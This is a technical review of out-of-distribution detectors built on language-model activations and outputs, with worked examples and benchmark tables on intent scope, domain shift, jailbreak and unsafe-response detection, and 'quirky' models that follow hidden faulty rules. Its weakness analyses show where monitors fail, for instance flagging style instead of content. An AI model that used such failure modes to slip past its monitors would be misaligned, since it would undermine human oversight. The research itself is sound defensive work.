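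The Gaussian does better than nearest-neighbour distance on a long, thin cluster with few members. Suppose the reference activations are (−20, 1), (−10, −1), (0, 0), (10, −1) and (20, 1). Their standard deviation is 14.1 in the first entry and 0.89 in the second. A new activation at (5, 0) fits the cluster, while one at (0, 4) lies well off its axis. Their nearest-neighbour distances are 5.0 and 4.0, which wrongly makes (5, 0) look less familiar. Their Mahalanobis distances are 0.35 and 4.5, which is the correct order. Fitting a Gaussian treats the gaps between members as part of the cluster, which is correct in this example but was wrong for the circle. With 200 activations spread along the same axis, the gaps would mostly close and a nearest-neighbour search would detect (0, 4) too.

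### Estimating the covariance

Like whitening, the formula fails when the reference set doesn't vary in some direction, and a variance that is merely tiny can make the result erratic. Sun and colleagues count this instability as a reason to prefer nearest neighbours. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces C with

(1 − s) C + s v I,

where v is the average variance of the entries, I is the identity matrix and s is between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates s from the reference data. Min and colleagues use it when they combine their layer scores.

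Too much shrinkage removes the Gaussian's advantage. In the thin cluster, s = 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the second entry from 0.89 to 3.3, so the distance of (0, 4) drops from 4.5 to 1.2, less than the 1.5 of the reference activations at either end. With s = 0.01, the distance of (0, 4) is 3.0, and the detector still works.

Activations of very different lengths also violate the Gaussian assumption. Müller and Hein linked the Mahalanobis detector's uneven results across image models to large variations in activation length, which explains why scaling activations to unit length helped so much.

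### Rejecting requests outside a system's scope

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, used Mahalanobis distance to reject requests that a dialogue system couldn't handle. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort requests by intent, then measured the distance from each new request to the nearest intent's average, using one covariance matrix for all intents. On CLINC150, which has 150 intents, the AUROC was 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the classifier's confidence. They reported FPR95 under both conventions. Accepting 95% of familiar requests let through 7.3% of unfamiliar ones, and catching 95% of unfamiliar requests flagged 6.8% of familiar ones.

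Fine-tuning packed the requests for each intent tightly around their average. Familiar requests varied mainly in about as many directions as there were intents. Unfamiliar requests also deviated in the remaining directions, where λᵢ is small, so even a modest deviation adds a lot to the Mahalanobis distance. This pattern did not appear without fine-tuning. It probably explains why Mahalanobis distance far outperformed Euclidean distance, which gives every direction equal weight.

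Using one overall average instead of one per intent made little difference and worked better when training data were scarce. This suits a general assistant, whose stored requests rarely have intent labels. The detector still performed poorly on near-OOD requests. For example, it accepted "read my friend's text message" because sending a text message was a known intent.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

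*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) addresses this weakness in classifiers by subtracting a second distance:

relative score = d(z)² − d₀(z)².

Here d is the distance to the nearest class, and d₀ is the distance to a background Gaussian fitted to all classes together.

Suppose activations vary in 100 independent directions, only one of which distinguishes the familiar class from similar inputs. Within the class, every direction has a standard deviation of 1. The background has a standard deviation of 3 in the distinguishing direction and 1 in the others. Familiar inputs have an average squared distance of 100, with a standard deviation of 14. An unfamiliar input that is 3 units from the class mean in the distinguishing direction averages 108, well within the ordinary variation of familiar inputs. Subtracting the squared background distance cancels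 the other 99 directions. Familiar inputs now score 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the unfamiliar input scores 8.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) extends the idea to models that turn one text into another, such as summarisers. These models have no classes, so the familiar Gaussian describes the model's usual texts and the background Gaussian describes a broader range of texts.

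Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried a version that needs neither classes nor background texts. They subtracted a distance that uses only the variance of each entry and ignores correlations:

score(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ)ᵀ D⁻¹ (z − μ),

where D is C with every number off the diagonal set to zero. The reference set consisted of conversations in which crowdworkers asked an assistant for help. The unfamiliar inputs came from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies. Larger models and middle layers gave the best results, with a top AUROC of about 0.85 in a model with 52 billion parameters.

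Showing the detector ten harmful examples raised the AUROC to 0.94. A model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86 when also given ten examples, which was higher than a model 4,000 times as large reached without them. Bai and colleagues valued the version without examples because it might reject strange requests of any kind, but they acknowledged that it was clearly worse at detecting harmful ones. The crowdworkers wrote the two sets under different instructions, so the scores may partly reflect a difference in style.

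The simplified score can miss activations with unusually large entries. For example, if two entries each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, an activation at (1, −1) goes against the correlation and scores 18, while an ordinary one at (1, 1) scores −0.9. An activation at (3, 3) is unusually large in both entries, but it scores −8.5, which makes it look more familiar than the one at (1, 1).

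*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports that the simplified score did worse than plain Mahalanobis distance in preliminary tests. It notes that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found the same, though that paper mainly applied Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of small classifiers at every layer instead of to raw activations. Plain Mahalanobis distance is still used. For example, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) adds it to a guard model, a classifier trained to judge whether a conversation is safe.

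### Mixtures, boundaries and centres

A Gaussian mixture describes the reference set as several clouds instead of one. The density at z is

p(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, C₁) + … + π_M N(z; μ_M, C_M),

where each N is a Gaussian density and the weights π add up to 1. The score is −log p(z). With one Gaussian for each group on the circle, the input at 15 degrees is 0.6 standard deviations from the nearer mean, while the input at 55 degrees is at least 5.5 from both. The mixture therefore agrees with the nearest neighbour, but the operator has to choose the number of clouds. A full covariance matrix for each cloud would need a lot of data, so each cloud often gets only one variance per entry.

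A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the reference set. With the usual kernel, its score is

ρ − [α₁ exp(−γ‖z − z₁‖²) + … + αₙ exp(−γ‖z − zₙ‖²)],

where training sets ρ and the weights α. A reference activation lowers the score only of inputs near it, and γ determines how near. Most weights are zero, so the detector has to store only the activations with positive weights, called support vectors. A setting ν limits the share of reference activations that may fall outside the boundary, and at least the same share become support vectors.

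Distance to the nearest cluster centre is simpler still. It treats clusters as round and equally wide, so it would fail on the thin cluster in the same way as nearest-neighbour distance. Some methods instead train a network to move familiar activations towards one or more learned centres. But the network may also move unfamiliar activations there, since nothing in its training discourages this.

The table compares the methods for a million reference activations with 4,096 entries each, using exhaustive search for the nearest neighbour.

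| Score | Numbers stored | Multiplications per input | Assumed shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion | none |
| One Gaussian | 8.4 million | 17 million | one ellipsoid |
| 100 Gaussians, one variance per entry | 0.8 million | 0.8 million | 100 ellipsoids aligned with the entries |
| One-class support vector machine, ν = 0.1 | at least 410 million | at least 410 million | a smooth boundary at a scale set by γ |
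| 100 cluster centres | 0.4 million | 0.4 million | round clusters of equal width |

The single Gaussian takes as many multiplications as a search through 4,096 stored activations, so a nearest-neighbour search needs fewer multiplications if fewer stored activations are enough.

### Safe and unsafe responses in six models

Chen and colleagues compared most of these methods on six instruction-tuned models, from Qwen2-1.5B to Gemma 4 26B. For each model they collected about 206,000 safe examples and used 80% of them to fit the detectors. The examples covered mathematics, code, general knowledge and everyday instructions, and included the safe portions of the benchmarks that supplied the unsafe examples, so the detectors were also fitted to harmless material from those sources. The unsafe examples were harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks.

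Their own detectors use a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. An input to Llama-3-8B activates about 66 of these on average. The simpler detector, called here the frequency-mask detector, works in three steps.

1. Group the feature vectors of the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and store the centre of each.
2. Keep only the features that are most often active across the safe examples, between 25 and 400 depending on the model.
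3. Find the centre nearest to the new response and add up the absolute differences from it over the kept features.

A learned-mask detector instead selects features separately for each cluster and measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activation from those features. Neither detector measures the distance to individual stored neighbours, and Chen and colleagues didn't use nearest-neighbour search as a baseline.

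The table shows results for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, averaged over the three unsafe categories. The supervised probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Range across models | Unsafe examples caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 0.909 | 0.896–0.919 | 62% |
| Frequency mask | 0.904 | 0.856–0.937 | 47% |
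| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 0.861–0.942 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.893 | 0.843–0.914 | 48% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.858 | 0.829–0.886 | 44% |
| Several learned centres | 0.692 | 0.665–0.712 | 38% |
| One learned centre | 0.491 | 0.389–0.665 | 6% |
| Supervised probe | 0.986 | 0.972–0.993 | 94% |

The best four methods have almost the same AUROC, but at a 5% false alarm rate the learned mask and the mixture catch many more unsafe examples than the other two. The supervised probe performs much better than all of them. On Qwen2-1.5B, every detector fitted only to safe examples had an AUROC below 0.80. Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples, so an operator who has none might get worse results.

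Chen and colleagues measured a low effective dimension within clusters, which supports their premise that similar inputs share a few active features. The dimension was higher across all safe examples together, at 43 to 78 on three of the models. The evidence that a detector has to select sparse features explicitly is weaker, because the mixture did equally well on ordinary activations. Selecting the most frequent features separately for each cluster, which should exploit the local structure best, lowered the mean AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790.

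Within a cluster, safe and unsafe responses also activated nearly the same selected features, but at different strengths. A detector that recorded only which features were active would therefore miss most of the signal.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the fitted frequency-mask detector and an ideal version disagree about safe inputs. Apart from errors in the clustering, constants and logarithms, the bound shrinks as

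√(Ks/n),

where K is the number of clusters, s is the largest number of kept features that vary within a cluster and n is the number of safe examples. With K = 100, n = 165,000 and s at its maximum of 400, this is 0.49, which is too loose to guarantee much in practice. The bound also doesn't address whether unsafe inputs lie farther away, as they acknowledge.

### Harmless inputs from new sources

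The frequency-mask detector did much worse when Chen and colleagues added harmless inputs from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. Neither source was in the reference set. AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models. A threshold that flagged 5% of safe inputs from the original sources flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless inputs.

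A single threshold suits some clusters much better than others. On Llama-3-8B, 98 clusters had at least ten safe examples. The detector flagged none of the safe examples in 71 of these clusters and more than half of them in seven.

Chen and colleagues corrected this by replacing the score s in each cluster c with

a_c s + b_c.

They fitted the two numbers for each cluster using labelled examples. When a cluster had few labels, they pulled that cluster's numbers towards values fitted to all clusters together. With 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, AUROC rose to at least 0.962 on every model for both the frequency-mask and the learned-mask detector. The share of new harmless inputs flagged fell to at most 4.1%.

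The correction works because unsafe and new harmless inputs gather in different clusters, so the fit can learn which clusters to treat as harmless. Between two and nine clusters contained half of the unsafe examples, and between one and three others contained half of the new harmless ones. But Chen and colleagues tested the correction on the same two harmless sources that supplied the labels, so a third source could cause the same false alarms. The 1% samples also contained about 3,100 unsafe and 540 harmless examples. A supervised probe in the same comparison reached between 0.953 and 0.981, so the fitted detectors had only a small advantage once labels were available.

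### Direct comparisons on decoder models

Two studies compare neighbour-based scores with Mahalanobis distance on the activations of models that generate text token by token. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) used LLaVA, which accepts pictures and text. The reference set was only 414 harmless inputs, each represented by the last token's activation at layer 16. A nearest-neighbour score with k = 3 detected jailbreaks from three collections with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.994 for Mahalanobis distance.

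This resembles the thin cluster, where few samples leave gaps between neighbours. In 4,096 dimensions, 414 activations also leave at least 3,683 directions with no measured variance. The covariance estimate must assign these directions an artificial spread, and if that spread is small, any deviation in them makes an input look strange. This sensitivity probably helped here because the harmless test inputs came from the same collection as the reference set and the jailbreaks came from others. It could also cause false alarms on harmless inputs from new sources.

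The gap was smaller when the detectors also had malicious examples and a trained projection reduced the activations to 256 entries. The score was then the distance to harmless examples minus the distance to malicious ones. At layer 16 of LLaVA, the average AUROC was 0.977 for nearest neighbours and 0.986 for Mahalanobis distance. At thresholds chosen from training data, the nearest-neighbour version caught 94% of attacks and flagged 10% of harmless inputs, while the Mahalanobis version caught 97% and flagged 15%. The nearest-neighbour search took 4.0 milliseconds and the Mahalanobis calculation took 7.7, compared with 638 for the model to process the prompt.

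Johnston and colleagues tested the local outlier factor on models that had learned to answer correctly for some named characters and to follow a faulty rule for others. The task was to detect the faulty cases. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the stored activations are around an input with how crowded they are around its neighbours, so a large distance counts for less where the stored activations are far apart. This could help with clusters of different widths, such as those for which a single threshold failed in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

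The local outlier factor had a higher average AUROC than Mahalanobis distance on both Mistral 7B (0.846 versus 0.816) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.762 versus 0.741), but the order varied by task. For addition on Llama, the local outlier factor scored 1.000 and Mahalanobis distance 0.925. On a task about which hemisphere a city is in, Mahalanobis distance did better on Mistral, scoring 0.812 versus 0.732. The two detectors' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they mostly succeeded and failed in the same places. Switching models changed the average AUROC more than switching detectors did.

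## Tests on text from unfamiliar topics and domains

Distance scores require access to a model's inner layers. Other detectors use only the model's output, such as the probabilities it gives to classes or words. Researchers have compared the two approaches mostly on detecting text that comes from another topic or domain, or that expresses an intent the system doesn't handle. Distance scores usually do better, but in many of the tests the familiar and unfamiliar texts also differ in length and format.

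### Scores read from the output

A classifier that sorts requests into C intents computes a raw output f for each intent and turns these into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C)].

The largest of these is the highest class probability, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The energy score leaves out the division:

energy score = log[exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C)].

For a classifier with two intents, raw outputs of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give a highest class probability of 0.88, but their energy scores are 2.1 and 12.1. The energy score reflects the overall size of the outputs, which is often larger for inputs like those in the training data. Neither score is reliable on text. Li and colleagues tested both, along with two similar scores, on BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar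 texts, all four scores accepted a large majority of unfamiliar ones.

Perplexity needs no classes. For a text with tokens u₁, …, u_N, it is

exp(−[log p(u₁) + log p(u₂ | u₁) + … + log p(u_N | u₁, …, u_{N−1})] / N).

If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is 2.8. It stays at 2.8 if the pattern continues to 200 tokens, because the formula divides by the number of tokens. The likelihood, the product of the probabilities, drops from 1/64 to about 10⁻⁹⁰.

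Perplexity measures how familiar a text is relative to the model's training data, not the airline's reference set. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) checked this with OLMo, a model whose training data are public, and found that perplexity correlates strongly with how often a text's word sequences occur in those data.

Repetition also lowers perplexity. One test set in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* adds "and true is true" five times to ordinary sentences. Perplexity did worse than guessing on this set because the model could easily predict the repeated words. The perplexity of a model's own output can also be low when the input is unfamiliar. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that a model can write with high confidence. In their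 own test on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the perplexity of the summaries had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.74 for nearest-neighbour distance on the output activations.

The likelihood ratio brings in the operator's own data. It compares a base model with a version fine-tuned on familiar text:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x).

Fine-tuning a model on flight requests makes such requests more probable, so the ratio of their probability under the base model to their probability under the fine-tuned model falls. An odd surname makes a request less probable under both models, so its effect on the ratio largely cancels. If the two models gave the true probabilities of unfamiliar and familiar text, no other score could catch more unfamiliar inputs at the same false-alarm rate. In practice, the base model only approximates the probabilities of unfamiliar text, and the detector has to run two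 models on every input.

### RoBERTa on new domains

Uppaal and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test of distance scores on a language model without fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, and took the activation of the first token, which can reflect the whole text because RoBERTa reads in both directions. Averaging the activations of all tokens gave almost identical results.

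The tests used eight pairs of datasets and one dataset split by topic. In seven pairs, the familiar texts were posts from 20 Newsgroups, which covers 20 subjects. The unfamiliar texts were sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs for testing inference (MNLI and RTE), picture captions (Multi30K), news items (NewsCategory) and requests to an assistant (CLINC150). The table gives AUROC and FPR95, which here is the share of unfamiliar texts accepted when 95% of familiar texts are accepted. The fine-tuned model was trained to classify the familiar texts for ten passes through the training data.

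| Familiar and unfamiliar texts | Nearest neighbour, no fine-tuning | Mahalanobis, no fine-tuning | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, SST-2 | 1.000 / 0% | 1.000 / 0% | 0.973 / 16% | 0.981 / 9% |
| Newsgroups, MNLI | 1.000 / 0% | 1.000 / 0% | 0.954 / 26% | 0.968 / 17% |
| Newsgroups, RTE | 1.000 / 0% | 1.000 / 0% | 0.922 / 41% | 0.945 / 29% |
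| Newsgroups, IMDB | 0.988 / 2% | 0.990 / 1% | 0.951 / 29% | 0.961 / 21% |
| Newsgroups, Multi30K | 1.000 / 0% | 1.000 / 0% | 0.949 / 26% | 0.962 / 18% |
| Newsgroups, NewsCategory | 1.000 / 0% | 1.000 / 0% | 0.939 / 34% | 0.957 / 23% |
| Newsgroups, CLINC150 | 1.000 / 0% | 1.000 / 0% | 0.953 / 25% | 0.964 / 19% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 0.967 / 21% | 0.996 / 0.4% | 0.865 / 74% | 0.893 / 62% |
| NewsCategory, split by topic | 0.816 / 85% | 0.550 / 94% | 0.924 / 49% | 0.887 / 48% |

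Without fine-tuning, both distances separated the newsgroup posts almost perfectly from everything else. Fine-tuning made detection worse on all eight pairs, but the distances still worked better than the output scores. With RTE as the unfamiliar text, 68% of its texts were accepted as familiar when the fine-tuned model's highest class probability was used for detection, and 47% when the energy score was used.

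The angles between activations explain much of the damage from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's activations for all the newsgroup posts form one narrow cluster. The averages of the 20 classes are only about 1.5 degrees apart, and a typical post is 4 degrees from its class average. After one pass of fine-tuning, these angles grow to about 91 and 20 degrees. The single cluster has split into many, and an unfamiliar text now tends to fall between the classes it most resembles.

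More fine-tuning makes unfamiliar text harder to detect and doesn't always make the classifier more accurate. On IMDB, accuracy was 93.8% after one pass through the training data and 93.9% after ten, while the share of SST-2 sentences accepted as familiar under the nearest-neighbour score rose from 43% to 74%. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early. An operator can also avoid the trade-off between detection and accuracy by using the original model for detection and the fine-tuned one for the task, but this requires running both models on each input. Training only a new output layer on top of the unchanged model takes less compute, but on the newsgroups it reached an accuracy of 61%, against 86% for full fine-tuning.

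The best k was 1. On the fine-tuned models, detection stayed good until k reached the size of a class, about 400 to 600 posts, and then got worse, as expected from the circle example. The model without fine-tuning had no separate class clusters, and detection stayed good at larger values of k.

### New topics in a familiar domain

The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of HuffPost news items by topic. The familiar topics included politics, crime, business and religion, and the unfamiliar ones included food, sport, travel and weddings. They kept near-duplicate categories, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", on the same side of the split. Without fine-tuning, the nearest-neighbour score misclassified 85% of the unfamiliar items as familiar, and Mahalanobis distance performed about as well as guessing.

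Both results occur because RoBERTa clusters texts from the same source tightly, which makes text from another source easy to detect but a new topic from the same source hard to detect. Unfamiliar news items were on average only 0.1 degrees farther from the nearest class average than familiar ones. One pass of fine-tuning increased this gap to 12 degrees, probably because learning to tell politics from crime makes the model represent topics more strongly in general. So different activations work best for detecting new domains and new topics. Gulati and colleagues' results on newsgroup embeddings fit this pattern, since their nearest-neighbour score also improved after fine-tuning.

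### LLaMA and cosine distance

RoBERTa is small and was not designed to generate text. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are Large Language Models at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, repeated the comparison on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Their cosine score is the highest cosine similarity between the last token's activation and any stored activation. This score ranks inputs exactly as the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 does.

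The output scores were based on the probabilities the model gave to the first token of each class name when it was asked to name the class of a text. Without fine-tuning, a model often doesn't answer with a class name, so these probabilities carry little information.

The near-OOD tests used banking and travel requests from CLINC150, with half of the intents in each domain treated as familiar. The table again gives AUROC and the share of unfamiliar texts accepted. The newsgroup rows are averages over several other datasets.

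| Familiar inputs | Model | Cosine | Mahalanobis | Highest class probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | 7B | 0.998 / 0% | 0.997 / 0% | 0.441 / 93% | 0.571 / 78% |
| Newsgroups | 7B, fine-tuned | 0.993 / 1% | 0.995 / 0.3% | 0.959 / 21% | 0.968 / 11% |
| Banking | 7B | 0.891 / 59% | 0.896 / 57% | 0.720 / 81% | 0.722 / 82% |
| Banking | 7B, fine-tuned | 0.964 / 15% | 0.958 / 23% | 0.936 / 27% | 0.930 / 23% |
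| Banking | 65B | 0.956 / 20% | 0.951 / 26% | 0.823 / 60% | 0.826 / 61% |
| Travel | 7B | 0.887 / 74% | 0.895 / 68% | 0.584 / 92% | 0.637 / 91% |
| Travel | 7B, fine-tuned | 0.978 / 5% | 0.980 / 5% | 0.942 / 12% | 0.948 / 11% |
| Travel | 65B | 0.976 / 8% | 0.959 / 18% | 0.739 / 75% | 0.755 / 68% |

Distance did better than the output scores in every row. Larger models did better on new intents, though unevenly. On banking, the 13B and 30B models were only slightly better than the 7B model, and most of the gain came with the 65B model. Fine-tuning the 7B model gave about the same gain.

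Fine-tuning also harmed the detection of new domains much less than it did in RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training the model to write the class name. When they attached a separate classifier instead, the distance scores got worse during training, as Uppaal and colleagues had found. With either method, too many passes over the training data made the scores somewhat worse.

Cosine distance performed about as well as Mahalanobis distance with the full validation set, although Liu and colleagues call it the superior detector. It had a clear advantage when there was very little data. With one example per class for fine-tuning and one per class in the reference set, cosine distance had an AUROC of at least 0.905 on every dataset, while Mahalanobis distance had 0.5 because there were too few examples to estimate a covariance matrix.

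Liu and colleagues attribute the good results to the geometry of the activations. The average cosine similarity between two CLINC150 requests was 0.9991 in RoBERTa-large, an angle of about 2 degrees, and 0.47 in LLaMA-7B, an angle of about 62 degrees. They argue that cosine distance can distinguish inputs only when their activations are spread out, as in LLaMA.

Their own results with RoBERTa weaken the argument. With newsgroups as the familiar text, cosine distance on RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of 0.998, the same as on LLaMA-7B. Detection requires unfamiliar inputs to be farther away than familiar ones, which can happen even inside a narrow cone if the familiar inputs are packed more tightly. The cone may explain the weaker result with SST-2 as the familiar text, where cosine distance scored 0.919 and Mahalanobis distance 0.971 on RoBERTa-large. Centring the activations would test this directly.

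### The likelihood ratio on the same datasets

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on familiar text and computed the likelihood ratio between each fine-tuned model and its base model. They reused the newsgroup pairs from Uppaal and colleagues, so the two sets of AUROCs can be compared.

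| Unfamiliar texts (newsgroups familiar) | Nearest neighbour, RoBERTa | Likelihood, Llama 2 7B | Likelihood ratio, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| MNLI | 1.000 | 0.020 | 1.000 |
| RTE | 1.000 | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Multi30K | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| NewsCategory | 1.000 | 0.014 | 1.000 |
| IMDB | 0.988 | 0.755 | 1.000 |

On these pairs, the ratio barely improves on a nearest-neighbour search that uses a model with less than a fiftieth of the parameters. In the likelihood column, an AUROC of 0.008 means that the film-review sentences nearly always had a higher likelihood than the newsgroup posts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length, since every extra token lowers the likelihood and newsgroup posts are much longer. Reversing the score, so that it flags the texts with the highest likelihood, would give an AUROC of 0.992 on SST-2 and 0.998 on Multi30K.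 Something close to a word count is therefore enough to solve most of this benchmark.

The ratio is not divided by length either. If fine-tuning makes each token of a familiar text 10% more probable, a familiar text of 200 tokens has a ratio of about 5 × 10⁻⁹. A familiar text of ten tokens has a ratio of 0.39, so it looks far less familiar even though fine-tuning helped each token equally. This helps the detector when the familiar texts are long and the unfamiliar ones are short. The detector lacks this advantage on IMDB, whose reviews are also long, but the ratio still separated them perfectly.

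Tests within a domain were harder for the ratio as well. On CLINC150, where both the familiar and unfamiliar texts are short requests to an assistant, its AUROC was 0.917. Mahalanobis distance with intent labels, following Podolskiy and colleagues, reached 0.982. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels helped so much because CLINC150 has 150 intents. On SNIPS, which had only five familiar intents in this test, the ratio reached 0.993 and Mahalanobis distance 0.978.

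The ratio can also fail when unfamiliar text doesn't resemble normal language. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on legitimate messages only and used the ratio to find spam. The AUROC was 0.991 on one collection of emails but 0.866 on text messages, where the plain likelihood scored 0.960. Spammers misspell words to get past filters. These misspellings are improbable under both models, so they lower the likelihood but don't raise the ratio.

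The ratio also did poorly on short questions. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.13 when the unfamiliar inputs were yes-or-no questions on general topics. Zhang and colleagues then let the model answer and computed the ratio for the answer given the question, which raised the AUROC to 0.75. For a model fine-tuned on law, however, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.13, while the ratio for the answer by itself had 0.89. They recommend using the answer by itself, but this was no better than guessing in one test with a larger mathematics model.

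### Requests outside an agent's scope

Companies increasingly divide work among specialised agents, and each agent needs to turn away requests meant for another. In their May 2026 study, Shaheen and Mendelson treated this as out-of-distribution detection and compared a new score with the likelihood ratio on Gemma 2. They did not test nearest-neighbour distance or any other distance score.

Their score follows sparse-autoencoder features from layer to layer.

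1. Average the features over all tokens at each layer, drop those that are active on very many inputs, and keep the ten strongest of the rest.
2. Across the familiar texts, count how often feature i at one layer occurs with feature j at the next. This gives an estimated probability p(j | i).
3. For a new text, average −log p(j | i) over all 100 pairs of features at each step, and then over the layers. A high average means that the model processes the text through unusual combinations.

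On the newsgroup pairs, the 2B model's AUROC was between 0.917 and 0.985, lower than the likelihood ratio's, which was at least 0.998. Results within a domain varied more. The table includes Zhang and colleagues' results on the same datasets with other models.

| Dataset | Feature transitions, Gemma 2 2B | Likelihood ratio, Gemma 2 2B | Likelihood ratio, Llama 2 7B | Mahalanobis with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
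| ROSTD, assistant requests | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS, assistant requests | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150, assistant requests | 0.739 | 0.866 | 0.917 | 0.982 |
| AG News, average of four splits | 0.92 | 0.77 | – | – |

AG News contains stories on world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. Each split treats one category as familiar and the other three as unfamiliar. All four categories are written in much the same style, and the likelihood ratio's detection score fell from near-perfect to 0.77 on these splits.

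The new score failed on CLINC150. Shaheen and Mendelson think that the dataset's 150 intents are too narrow for the features to separate. The larger 9B model raised the AUROC on CLINC150 to 0.836 but lowered it on the other three datasets.

Another test used the 32 strongest entries of the raw activations in place of autoencoder features. With the same kind of sequence model, the AUROC on AG News fell from 0.912 to 0.753. This is weak evidence against nearest-neighbour distance on raw activations, because the test recorded only which entries were strongest and discarded their values.

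*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) includes a nearest-neighbour baseline. Balachandran fine-tuned RoBERTa on film-review sentences and tested it on other datasets. The nearest-neighbour AUROC was 0.924 for newsgroup posts, 0.883 for MNLI and 0.928 for AG News, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was about 0.01 higher on average. Balachandran then fine-tuned RoBERTa on newsgroups with one group left out. The hardest of the three held-out groups was on Macintosh hardware, with an AUROC of only 0.571 for the nearest-neighbour score and 0.514 for Mahalanobis distance.

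A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds could distinguish the Macintosh posts from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.91, so the activations contained much of the information needed to tell them apart. But the Macintosh posts differed from familiar posts in a direction in which familiar posts also vary, and a detector built only from familiar posts can't identify that direction as the relevant one.

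In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) learn boundaries around several clusters of familiar requests, using text embeddings from a small separate model. They report better results than their baselines on three sets of requests, including CLINC150. Such a detector works even when an operator can't read the main model's activations.

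### Topic or style

Two rows of the RoBERTa table come close to separating style from topic. IMDB and SST-2 both consist of film reviews labelled positive or negative, but IMDB has full reviews and SST-2 has single sentences. The HuffPost split changes the topic but keeps the publication and format the same. On RoBERTa without fine-tuning, nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance both detected the change of format better than the change of topic. The AUROC for nearest-neighbour distance was 0.967 for format and 0.816 for topic, and for Mahalanobis distance it was 0.996 and 0.550.

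For some uses, the detector would flag the wrong inputs. A sentiment classifier trained on full reviews may handle single sentences well, yet the detector would flag most of them. In an airline's assistant, it would likewise flag a long email that a passenger pastes in, but might pass a meal-voucher request of ordinary length.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, the results depended heavily on the choice of familiar text. The likelihood ratio had an FPR95 of 0% when the familiar text was newsgroup posts and 38% when it was CLINC150's own in-scope requests.

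The few-example results on LLaMA also suggest that the score detects coarse differences between datasets. With one example per class, the reference set for SST-2 had only two sentences, yet the cosine score still had an AUROC of 0.954 against other datasets. Two sentences are too few to represent the range of things people write about films, but they can represent what short pieces of film criticism have in common, which was mostly enough to separate them from captions, questions and newsgroup posts.

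The best controls in these studies are splits within one dataset: the HuffPost topics, the banking and travel intents, the AG News categories and the held-out newsgroups. They keep the source and much of the format constant, though topics can still differ in typical length. Uppaal and colleagues also cut texts off at 256 tokens, which reduces the difference in length between a long post and a caption but doesn't remove it. A stricter test would match familiar and unfamiliar texts by length, or at least report how well length alone separates them.

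Splitting one dataset into familiar and unfamiliar topics introduces labelling errors, which tend to make detectors look worse than they are. Shaheen and Mendelson examined the science and technology stories that their detector most confidently accepted as business news. Many covered technology companies' earnings, such as a smaller quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway. The content of these stories is business news, so they count as errors only because of their labels.

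A mistake in building the split can distort the results more. Balachandran found a test on scanned documents that treated memos as unfamiliar, although both the model's training data and the reference set contained them. When Balachandran removed the memos from both, the nearest-neighbour AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.924.

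## Use as a safety monitor

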